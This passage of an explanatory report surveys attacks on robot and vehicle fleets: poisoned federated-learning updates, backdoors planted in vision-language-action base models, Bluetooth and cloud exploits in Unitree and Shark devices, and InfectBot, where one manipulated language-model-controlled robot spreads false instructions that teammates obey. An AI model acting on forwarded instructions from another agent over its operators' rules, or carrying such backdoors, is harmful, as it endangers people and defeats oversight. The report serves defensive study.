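2. It compares the merged detection of each of these objects with what the car's own sensors detect. If the two agree, it stops there.
3. If they disagree, it compares the vehicles' feature maps only in the area around the object, where a small change is much easier to detect.

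PoseGuard mainly detects unusually strong features, which an attacker can avoid. In single-frame tests on simulated data, an attacker who kept them at normal strength still moved the car close to the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attacks. The high detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt. The team does not report how often the weaker attack would cause a car to brake.

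False alarms are also a problem. If a harmless object had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm in each frame, a car that processes ten frames per second would get one about every two seconds. PoseGuard's first two steps should reduce this rate, but the paper's single-frame comparison used only the third step. The paper also does not specify what the car should do after an alarm.

A car could ignore shared data about objects that it can see well itself. This would defeat many small-shift attacks, because the target is usually nearby and visible. But the car has to know reliably which areas its own sensors cover, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider this unsolved. Another option is protected hardware that proves a car ran the correct software on its sensor data. They judge this too slow for real-time use.

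Other attackers choose where and when to place each fabrication so that it gets past the defences. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes one such attack, which reduced the success rates of leading defences by up to 62%. Shared data can also do harm without creating a believable false object. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) sent data that took the software on a real test vehicle more than 3 seconds per frame to process. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres in 3 seconds.

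### Several attackers, or no trusted vehicle

Defences that look for the odd one out become weaker when several vehicles send false feature maps. The false maps may resemble each other, so an accurate map can seem to be the exception. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three comparisons to prevent this. It checks whether a vehicle's whole feature map resembles the others, whether it differs from them in particular small areas, and whether its structure fits what the receiving car's own sensors show. The last comparison matters most when false maps are in the majority, because they can't change what the car's own sensors show.

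The team tested this against *Pretend Benign*, a 2025 attack that makes false features look like those of an honest partner and places errors where the victim's own view is poor. With four attackers, their method kept an average precision of 69 out of 100, while defences based on a single comparison scored much lower. The score counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the real object by at least 30%, so detections counted as correct may still have considerable errors in position. The attackers worked independently, and coordinated ones could be harder to detect.

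GLST still assumes that the receiving car's own data are correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, because an attacker could aim false laser signals at the car's lidar. Its method instead compares each result with the previous frame. Traffic changes little in the tenth of a second between frames, and in tests their similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one.

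When a frame looks suspicious, the method divides the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's merged result against the last good frame. Over many frames, it estimates the number of attackers from the share of checks that give a normal result, η:

number of attackers ≈ log₂(1/η)

For example, if a quarter of the checks are normal, the method estimates that there are two attackers. It then excludes the two vehicles that appeared least often in normal groups. The method needed about 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to 79–87% of its pre-attack level.

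The first frame has to be correct, or the method starts with a false reference. The method is also better suited to large disturbances than to small ones. The similarity is the number of matching objects divided by the total number of distinct objects in the two frames. If one of ten objects disappears and the other nine match, the similarity is 0.9, which is higher than the normal average. A car shifted by half a metre could still count as a match and not reduce the similarity.

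### How much of this is on the road?

Cars on public roads share much less data than most of these attacks require. Volkswagen has sold cars that communicate directly by radio since launching the eighth-generation Golf in 2019, but they exchange positions and hazard warnings, not laser points or feature maps. Zhang, Jin and colleagues mention road trials of vehicle communication in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. Hu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to May 2026, still treat safe use in real traffic as a research problem. There is little public evidence that production cars merge other vehicles' sensor data in ordinary driving.

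Researchers have run these attacks on simulated or recorded data and on test vehicles, mostly with open-source research software. Commercial systems may have unpublished defences. The percentages therefore show which weaknesses exist, but not how often an attack would succeed on the road.

Object boxes are closer to practical use than feature maps. SAE J3224, a 2022 US standard for sharing sensor data between vehicles, defines messages that list detected objects. With such lists, erasing an object is very hard, but inventing one is easy. Shifting one is also easy, according to Zhang, Zhang and Mao, because the software keeps only one of several overlapping boxes and an attacker can make it keep the false one. LUCIA and the last step of PoseGuard could not help because they compare feature maps. A car that receives only boxes would have to check them against its own sensors, other vehicles'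 lists and the sender's earlier reports.

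## What happens when robots share what they have learned?

A flaw in a shared model stays in every robot that uses the model until somebody corrects it, whereas a false object disappears from a car's picture of the road once the car has passed it. The flaw may come from a malicious participant, poor training data or a programming mistake. Sharing also speeds up repairs, because one correction can reach the whole fleet within days.

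Robots can share what they learn in two ways. A company can collect data from all its robots, train one model and send it back to them. In federated learning, each robot instead trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a server. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives three reasons for using federated learning with cars: privacy laws restrict the collection of camera images, central training leaves the cars' own computers unused, and sending raw images takes up a lot of radio capacity. But the server never sees the images, so it cannot check whether a car labelled them correctly.

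Federated learning is less well established for vision-language-action models, the large models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Co-VLA* (2026) warns that averaging models from robots with different tasks may give a poor shared model even if every robot is honest. Its own method nearly matched the results of central training, but *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether such models keep their earlier abilities when robots at many sites adapt them together.

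### How one robot can outweigh nine

A model consists of thousands to billions of numbers, called parameters. The usual way to combine the robots' models is to average each parameter:

w(t+1) = Σ_k n_k w_k(t+1) / Σ_k n_k

Here w_k(t+1) is the parameter's value after robot k trains in this round, and n_k is the number of examples the robot used. Robots that train on more examples have more influence.

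Suppose ten robots train on the same number of examples, and the shared model averages their proposed changes, weighted by how many examples each robot reports. Nine propose changing a parameter by +1, and one proposes −41. The mean is (9 − 41)/10 = −3.2, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction from what nine robots proposed. If the tenth robot also falsely reports ten times as many examples as each of the others, the weighted mean becomes −21.1. Because robots can misreport their counts in this way, Liu and Papadimitratos give every vehicle the same weight.

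The median, the middle value, stays at +1. So does a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest, much like the filter for sensor values. Other methods compare whole updates. Krum picks the update with the smallest total distance from the others, which in the example would be one of the nine updates of +1. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that are very similar, because attackers who work together often send nearly the same one. In the example, it would therefore give less weight to those nine updates.

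### Changes too small to stand out

Honest robots often propose different values. Suppose a server combines proposals by taking their median. Seven honest robots propose −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three attackers all propose +2. The median of the ten values is 1.5, although the honest median is 0. The server cannot reject +2 as extreme, because one honest robot proposed the same value and another proposed more.

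*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that such small changes can add up over many rounds until training fails. To counter this, each robot can average its own updates over several rounds before sending them, which reduces random differences between honest robots. If honest robots' proposals then ranged only from −0.3 to 0.3, a proposal of +2 would be easy to detect. But averaging doesn't remove lasting differences, such as those between a robot in a cold store and one in a sunny yard.

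A group of attackers can also split one harmful change into several updates that look harmless. *FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers vehicles with valid identities that do this to a shared model that predicts how traffic will develop. They keep the model's short-term predictions accurate and distort the longer-term ones that the planning software uses, so a test of short-term accuracy would not reveal the problem. Late updates make the attack harder to detect, because an honest car that trained on an old version of the model sends an update that differs more from the rest, and the server has to tolerate such differences.

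Liu and Papadimitratos tested how well common defences work when many vehicles pursue the same goal. They simulated 100 vehicles that learned to classify road surfaces from real camera images. Thirty of them labelled water-covered roads as dry, which takes no special skill. The server used 20 randomly chosen vehicles in each of 60 rounds. The results for one of six neural networks were:

| Method | Water classified as dry | Water classified correctly | All images classified correctly |
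|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 5.2% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Plain averaging | 41.1% | 29.7% | 78.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 37.8% | 25.8% | 78.5% |
| Median | 31.5% | 26.4% | 78.8% |
| Krum | 28.0% | 28.2% | 66.4% |
| FedTrident | 6.4% | 74.7% | 85.1% |

With plain averaging, overall accuracy fell by only 7 percentage points, but the share of water-covered roads that the model called dry rose eightfold. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss this. Using the median or trimmed mean instead barely helped, because 30% of the vehicles can shift the middle values too.

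FedTrident compares only the parameters that distinguish the two road types on which the updates disagree most. It sorts the updates into two groups and discards the denser one, since the attackers' updates resemble each other. A vehicle that repeatedly ends up in the discarded group is excluded. The method also worked in tests with more uneven data. However, honest cars that all drove through the same storm might also form a dense group and have their updates discarded.

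### The one robot that has driven on ice

Suppose the proposal of −41 comes from the only robot that has driven on ice, and the change would make the fleet brake earlier on ice. Taking the median discards it, just as it would discard an attack. The lone robot next to a fire had the same problem, but a second robot could drive over and check. Nobody can check a model update that way. The server can test the update on its own images, but this helps only if those images include ice.

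Median, trimmed mean and Krum all rely heavily on honest participants having similar data, according to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025). Harmful updates become harder to tell from honest ones as the participants' data differ more, a point also made in *ProDiGy* (2025).

*FUSE* (2026) measured how often filters rejected honest updates, focusing on the fifth that came from participants whose data the current model handled worst. A robot on ice would probably be in this group if the model had learned mostly from dry roads. A filter based on update size rejected 22% to 36% of these honest updates, and 92% under the worst attack, while stopping 61% to 69% of Byzantine updates. A second method rejected at most 6% of the honest updates in this group but stopped only 14% to 37% of the Byzantine ones. The paper's own method rejected at most 10%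 of these honest updates and stopped 86% to nearly 100% of the Byzantine ones.

A server can also limit how far an update pulls the model instead of rejecting it. If the limit were 5, the proposal of −41 would count as −5 and the mean would be +0.4, so the robot on ice would have some influence. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that such limits can give biased results, and fail when the data differ greatly and many updates are bad. Its alternative ignores any update beyond a certain distance. This stops attackers from pulling the model with distant updates, but it would also ignore a correct lesson about ice beyond that distance.

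### A swarm that learns to predict movement

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested federated learning without a central server. In the simulation, 15 small robots drove around a 5-by-5-metre arena and recorded the paths of robots they met. Every 100 seconds, each robot trained a small neural network to predict these paths and submitted the model to a smart contract. The contract averaged the models once seven robots had submitted theirs.

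Without protection, a single robot that sent random parameters prevented the swarm from learning a useful model. The team therefore added three safeguards:

- Each robot starts with 21 tokens and pays 5 to submit a model, so an attacker cannot flood the swarm with submissions under invented names.
- The contract rejects a model if its parameters differ from the shared ones by more than 0.05 on average, about five times the usual difference.
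- It ranks the seven accepted models by how close their distance from the shared model is to the median distance. The two lowest-ranked robots lose tokens to the other five.

The researchers then tried up to seven Byzantine robots of three kinds. The first kind again sent random parameters. The contract rejected these, and the number of these robots hardly affected the prediction error. Learning took longer, though, because fewer robots contributed usable models.

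The second kind sent back the previous shared model without training it. These models passed the distance check because they were identical to the one the contract compared them with. They slowed learning and left a larger final error. The ranking reliably penalized these robots only when there were three or fewer, because four can supply a majority of the seven submissions. If the seven submissions came from randomly chosen robots, five Byzantine robots out of 15 would have a majority in about 10% of rounds, and seven would have one in about 40%.

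Robots of the third kind guessed the next shared model from the size of its last change. They collected no data and did no training, but when there were three or more of them, they earned more tokens than the honest robots. Their guesses did little visible harm beyond slowing the learning. The danger is that they could later use their tokens to manipulate the model, but the team didn't simulate this.

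This approach would be hard to use with today's large robot models. The swarm's network had only 2,848 parameters, and each submission added 16.7 kilobytes to the record on every robot. At the same rate, submitting a model with 7 billion parameters would add about 41 gigabytes. Submitting changes to only a small part of the model would add less.

### Hidden triggers

Poisoned training can also plant a backdoor in a model, which then works normally until a certain object or pattern, called the trigger, appears. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (2022) showed that a malicious participant in federated learning could plant a backdoor in a shared model for robots that follow spoken or written directions through buildings. Poisoned updates can also spread without a server. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), simulated vehicles learned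 to detect threats by exchanging updates directly. The attacker changed labels from "malicious" to "benign" at some of the vehicles, and the attack succeeded in every scenario tested.

Many robots can also get the same backdoor if their models were built from the same base model. Companies often download a base model and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own robots and tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied an attacker who poisons the base model before anyone downloads it. The attacker has no access to the fine-tuning, which uses only clean data.

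Fine-tuning usually removes backdoors by overwriting parameters. Zhou and colleagues found that it changes the parts of the model that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. So they planted the backdoor only in the more stable parts and used everyday objects, such as a blue mug, as triggers. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still worked in 95% of cases in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 32% for an earlier method. It worked in 80% of cases on a real robot arm. Without the trigger, the simulated robot completed 95.0% of its tasks, compared with 96.4% with an unpoisoned model, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

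These percentages measure how often the trigger made the robot fail its task, not whether an attacker can make the arm carry out any chosen movement. The team also used only one real arm for three tabletop tasks, so the spread to several fleets is an inference, though a reasonable one, since every company that downloaded the model would start with the same poisoned parameters.

An attacker may need very little poisoned data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger using poisoned examples that made up only 1% of the training data. In one set of simulated tasks, the trigger worked in 86.4% of cases, and the robot still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. However, their attacker also controlled the training procedure. A single robot that contributed 1% of a fleet's data would not, so its attack would probably be weaker.

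### The arithmetic of common-mode failure

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, whether the robots fail independently or all depend on the same flawed model. The difference is in how the failures are distributed:

| | Independent failures | One fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
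| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than five failures | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Failures on a bad day | Usually six | 1,000 |

If robots failed independently, an operator who can handle five broken robots a day would face more than that about once every 4.5 years, and usually only one too many. With the shared flaw, the whole fleet would fail about once every 2.7 years.

The shared flaw is also harder to find by testing. In a 100-day trial, the independent fleet would have about 100 failures for engineers to study. The fleet with the shared flaw would have a 90% chance of having none, which would make it look much safer.

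Most fleets fall between these extremes. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each robot's risk, the fleet still averages one failure a day, but all 1,000 robots fail together about once every 27 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, which can range from the expense of 1,000 stopped warehouse robots to the danger of 1,000 cars that cannot recognise a hazard.

### One software release, 3,067 robotaxis

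Waymo's cars made the same mistake around school buses in autumn 2025 because they ran the same software. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that some cars stopped or slowed for such a bus but then drove on too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's software already had a rule that cars should not hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The rule did not cause this fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

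Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of them estimated to have the defect. No collisions resulted, but the police issued 12 citations. According to NHTSA, the case that led to its investigation involved a car that drove around a bus close to children who were getting off. NHTSA also reported that cars using Waymo's system drove about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 16 million miles over the eight weeks between the first known case and the last update.

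This differs from the example of 1,000 simultaneous failures because the flaw, though present in all the cars, only had an effect when a car met a school bus in certain circumstances. Several cars can still meet the same circumstances on the same day. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

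The number of cars that one flaw can affect has grown with Waymo's fleet. A May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). By November 2026, two recalls filed on the same day each covered 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### One correction for every car

Shared software also lets a whole fleet learn from one car's mistake, whereas human drivers would each have to learn the lesson separately. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road it could not cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* dates the company's first operational changes to the same day, and NHTSA says the recall covered 3,791 cars. After the freeway incidents in May, Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June.

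However, an inadequate correction reaches every car just as quickly. The NTSB is investigating school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026, after Waymo had updated its whole fleet. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update was complete. The original flaw may not have caused them, but the update did not end the problem.

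The freeway problem also returned. Rivers counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo still had no permanent fix by the end of November.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, an operator updates a few robots, watches them and then gradually updates the rest. This limits how many robots get a new flaw, and works best if the flaw appears quickly. Waymo released its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. But the first known case of the original fault came after the faulty release was in wide use, so that release's earlier stages had not exposed it.

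A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the cars had tried the release first, they would have driven about 100,000 miles a week and had about a 70% chance of receiving no citation in four weeks. Careful monitoring finds cases that the police miss, so the real chance of detecting the problem would probably have been higher. For rare situations, an operator still needs simulations or recorded traffic as well as a small first stage.

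### Going back to an earlier version

If a new version is worse, an operator can return to the previous one, which engineers call a rollback. FedTrident can do this automatically during training. Its server tests each new model and keeps the old one if recognition of the attacked road type has fallen past a threshold, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. Because the server compares each model only with the previous round's, a model that lost 5 points in each of six rounds would pass every time and end up 30 points worse. Also comparing each model with the best earlier version would catch this.

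Rolling the model back to an earlier version also removes what honest robots have learned since then. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore subtract an excluded vehicle's past contributions from the current model. For example, if the vehicle sent an update of −41 for one parameter in each of three rounds with ten participants, it shifted the average by −4.1 each time, so the server adds 12.3 to that parameter. The correction is approximate because the other vehicles trained on the corrupted model in the meantime.

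Returning a vehicle to an older software release may remove other safety corrections. Waymo's filing on the school buses describes a new correction rather than a return to the release before August. Switching off one function can be safer than changing versions. Waymo did this in April and May, when it restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the causes.

### Keeping some robots different

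An operator can also run different models on different robots. If 1,000 robots were divided equally between two unrelated models, each with a 0.1% daily chance of failing, 500 robots would fail on about two days in a thousand, and all 1,000 would fail together on one day in a million. But the expected number of robot failures would be the same as with a single model, and the operator would have to test and correct two models instead of one.

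The benefit depends on the models being unrelated. Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems shared the flaw on flooded roads, and the two recalls in November 2026 each covered both generations. Attacks can also carry over between models. In one case, an attacker who knew only a different perception model could still shift a car's reported position. Fine-tuning the same base model separately for each site provides even less protection, because a backdoor can survive in the parts that fine-tuning hardly changes, as the one planted by Zhou and colleagues did.

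## Can one compromised robot take over others?

A compromised robot can attack others in its fleet directly, whereas a flawed software release reaches them through the company that issues it. The robot can send the others code that exploits a flaw in their software. If language models control the robots, it can instead send false messages that lead to unsafe actions. Researchers have tried the first method on two real robots in one room, and the second on simulated teams of up to nine robots. In 2026, the credentials of a single robot vacuum turned out to give access to thousands of others in people's homes, with no need for an infection to spread between them.

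### Code that passes from robot to robot

Many robots use Bluetooth to let their owners connect them to Wi-Fi from a phone. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in this function in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaws, known together as UniPwn, let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot.

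Two mistakes made this possible. All the robots contained the same secret keys, which Makris had published in July, so anyone could pose as an authorized user. The robots also failed to check the Wi-Fi settings they received, so an attacker could use those settings to make the robots run other code.

UniPwn is wormable, meaning one infected machine can infect the next without human help. An infected robot can use its own Bluetooth transmitter to search for other Unitree robots and attack them in the same way. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers, describes how an attacker could also take over one robot and walk it towards others, taking control of them as they came into range. The infection could probably spread between models too, because they share firmware (the software built into the machine), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the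 US government's database of security flaws. However, Makris and Finisterre's published proof of concept only restarted a robot.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company told them in July that a fix might take years, then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. But on 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw it had described. An owner who read the announcement and installed the latest update could easily have believed the robot was safe.

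### A second flaw, tried on two robots

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed UniBLEed, another way to take over a Unitree robot by Bluetooth. It affects the EDU version of the G1 humanoid with firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE.

This time each robot had its own key, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted it for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. The key unlocked the robot's Wi-Fi setup, where a programming mistake gave an attacker full control. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could then switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms.

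Laflamme's test on two G1 robots in the same room showed that one compromised robot could attack another. It did not measure how often the attack would succeed among dozens of robots with walls and radio interference between them. Paganini also considers it unclear how far a chain reaction would spread in the real world.

Unitree handled this report much better. By early August it had added the missing ownership check to its cloud service and paid Laflamme $5,000. The check runs on Unitree's servers, so it took effect without robot updates. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the check blocks the exact attack Laflamme demonstrated. It does not stop someone who already has a robot's key or whose account is linked to that robot. The mistakes in the robot's own software are harder to fix, and by 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm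 any firmware version that fixed them.

### How far would an infection spread?

The outcome depends on how many robots each infected robot infects in turn. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, R. Suppose an infected robot comes within Bluetooth range of eight others, and each attack has a 60% chance of success. These figures are only an illustration, since the test with two robots provides no estimate of either. They give

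R = 8 × 0.6 = 4.8.

If the operator has patched a share v of the robots, only the rest can be infected, so R falls to 4.8 × (1 − v). An infection dies out when R is below 1, so the operator needs to patch more than 1 − 1/4.8, or about 79%, of the robots.

| Share of robots patched | New infections per infected robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 | Grows almost fivefold at each step |
| 70% | 1.44 | Still grows |
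| 80% | 0.96 | Dies out after 25 robots on average |
| 90% | 0.48 | Dies out after about 2 robots on average |

An operator should therefore aim well above the threshold. At 80%, the infection dies out, but only after infecting an average of 25 robots, including the first.

The threshold also rises if infected robots try again after a failure. With two independent attempts on each neighbour, the chance of success is 84% instead of 60%, R is 6.7, and the operator has to patch more than 85% of the fleet. If the attack always succeeds eventually, the threshold is 87.5%.

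A fleet can exceed the patching threshold overall and still contain groups of robots in which an attack can spread. Suppose a company has 100 robots in each of ten warehouses and has patched every robot in eight of them. It has patched 80% of its fleet, which is above the 79% threshold, but R is still 4.8 in the two unpatched warehouses.

However, the formula overestimates spread among robots that stay in one place, because it assumes each infected robot keeps meeting new ones. If nine robots share a laboratory and never leave it, the infection stops at nine. A large outbreak would need robots that move between groups, or a second connection such as the internet.

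Halving the Bluetooth range would cut the area a robot can reach to a quarter, so each robot in an evenly spaced fleet would have two others in range instead of eight. R would fall to 1.2, which is still high enough for the infection to grow.

### One vacuum's certificate, 674,000 answers

An attacker can take over many robots without a worm if one robot's credentials give access to all the others through the maker's server. Robot vacuums from the US company SharkNinja connect to Amazon's cloud, where each identifies itself with a certificate. The server should let a vacuum send and receive only its own messages. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 took one apart and found that its certificate gave access to the messages of every Shark device in the same cloud region. Tom's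 Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes how someone who extracted the certificate could use it to run commands on the other vacuums with full control.

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that, in 24 hours, a researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region and about 674,000 devices answered a test command. An answer shows that the command reached the vacuum, not that the researcher took control of it. But the flaw exposed live camera images, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords.

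Authentication worked correctly. The server identified which vacuum each certificate belonged to, but it didn't limit which other vacuums that certificate could command. Patching the vacuums one by one would have been a poor defence, because with 674,000 machines in reach and a 60% chance of success, R falls below 1 only if at most one of them remains unpatched. Narrowing the certificate's permissions on the server protects all of them at once. SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July and told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" it.

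Other makers have made similar mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported on Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller. He extracted the token meant to prove he owned it, and DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw and did not exploit it. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 conference presentation by Qu, Xu and Xiao, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

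The vacuum cases involved customers' machines, so they are better evidence than the Bluetooth tests of how exposed robots are in ordinary use. They still show only what an attacker could have done, not actual harm from an attack.

*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that attackers can exploit most of the flaws in a new Robotic Hacking Community database without touching the robot. This doesn't mean that most of them could be used to spread a worm, because an infected robot would have to carry out the whole attack by itself, using its own radio. A count of flaws also doesn't show how many robots have them. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most UK households small at present.

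### Containing malicious code

Owners can reduce the risk before a patch arrives. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. They need to do both because UniPwn can spread directly from one robot to another over Bluetooth, even if neither is on a network. But he told IEEE Spectrum that owners have to hack the robot to secure it properly, which few of them could do.

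Isolation also leaves the flaw in place. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* notes that the G1's weak authentication remains however carefully the owner separates its network. Isolation mainly helps by limiting the damage. If an operator divides 1,000 robots into ten groups of 100 that share no network and never come within radio range of each other, an infection that starts in one group can reach at most 100 robots. However, the groups cannot share maps or help each other with tasks, and a robot without internet access may get its updates late.

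Signed software protects against a different danger, altered updates, because the robot installs an update only if it has a valid signature from the maker. In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded that Unitree's updates lacked effective protection of this kind. The company encrypted them, but an attacker could obtain the key, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's products at the time. Signed updates avoid this weakness because the robots hold only the public key, which can check a signature but not create one.

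Signed software can still contain flaws. UniPwn exploited a flaw in Unitree's own software, which would have passed a signature check. Checking signatures every time the robot starts would help more, because the robot could then refuse to run altered software after a restart. Without such a check, an infected robot may be hard to clean. Makris warned that malicious code could block new firmware without the owner noticing, so the robot may never install the patch. A cleaned robot can also catch the infection again from a neighbour until it has the patch.

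Narrower permissions would have reduced the harm in several of these cases. The function that UniPwn exploited only had to change Wi-Fi settings, but it ran with full control of the robot. With fewer permissions, it could have exposed the Wi-Fi connection without giving the attacker access to the cameras and motors. The same principle applies between robots. A warehouse robot may need to tell others where it is, but it rarely needs permission to install software on them.

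### Why a robot believes its teammates

Some robots use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan what they do. The model receives the robot's instructions, its sensor reports and messages from other robots as text, and outputs the next action, such as moving to a point or switching on a camera. Other software then carries out the action. An attacker who can influence the text the model receives may be able to influence the robot's actions without exploiting any flaw in the code.

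Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and operators add rules of their own, such as an order to stay inside a patrol zone. If a stranger asks a robot to leave its zone, it may refuse because the request conflicts with that rule. But if the stranger gets it to say in its next status report that the zone's boundaries have changed, its teammates receive a routine update from a robot they are supposed to work with. The update doesn't require them to break a rule, so they can drive into the wrong area while still following the order to stay inside the zone.

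Security specialists call the first robot a confused deputy, a program whose legitimate authority someone else misuses. A digital signature does not help, because the teammate did send the report.

### InfectBot

In May 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack, which they called InfectBot, in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. The attacker could talk to only one robot and could not see or change its software. The robots had three tasks: patrolling a warehouse without leaving their zones, working in a hospital without filming private areas, and escorting a robot carrying dangerous cargo.

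The attacker first makes the entry robot more cooperative over several messages. That robot then passes a false instruction to its teammates as part of their normal coordination, and they pass it on. The attacker tries to trigger the unsafe actions only after the instruction has spread.

The team measured the spread with an infectiousness score from 0 to 1. For each robot other than the first, the score measures the share of the possible unsafe steps that the robot took. It gives more weight to steps caused by a message that had passed through several robots. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the robots were infected.

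The warehouse results for all five language models were:

| Language model | Released | Security score against direct attacks (out of 100) | Infectiousness | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 100 | 0.69 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 91 | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2025 | 65 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 77 | 0.52 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 100 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

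The score of 0.90 was the highest in the study. Full spread was fastest with Kimi K2 in the escort task, taking 3.0 rounds on average, although infectiousness there was only 0.63.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both got perfect scores for resisting direct attacks, yet unsafe behaviour still spread among the robots they controlled. Testing each robot separately would have missed the problem. Of the 832 unsafe events, 512 followed a message that another robot had forwarded. In 86 cases the message had made at least five hops. An operator who noticed the attack and disconnected the first robot might be too late, since the others could keep passing on the false instruction.

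Huang and colleagues also reported a stealthiness of 0.81 for the fastest attack, meaning that 81% of all messages went from one robot to another and the rest came from the attacker. This figure does not measure whether a person watching the robots would notice that they had left their zones.

All the reported results come from simulation. The simulated robots received commands through the same kind of interface as real Unitree robots, which makes the results more relevant to those robots. But real robots also have noisy sensors, delayed messages and people nearby who can step in. Some of these might stop an attack early, while others, such as noisy sensors, might make a robot rely even more on what its teammates report.

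The age of the models also limits the results. The newest one tested, GPT-5.1, is a year old, and later models may resist attacks better. Older models remain relevant because robots can keep using them. The researchers chose GPT-3.5-Turbo because the Go2's voice system had used it. For a model of any age, a better score against direct attacks is weak evidence that it will be safe in a team of robots.

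### Who gets to decide?

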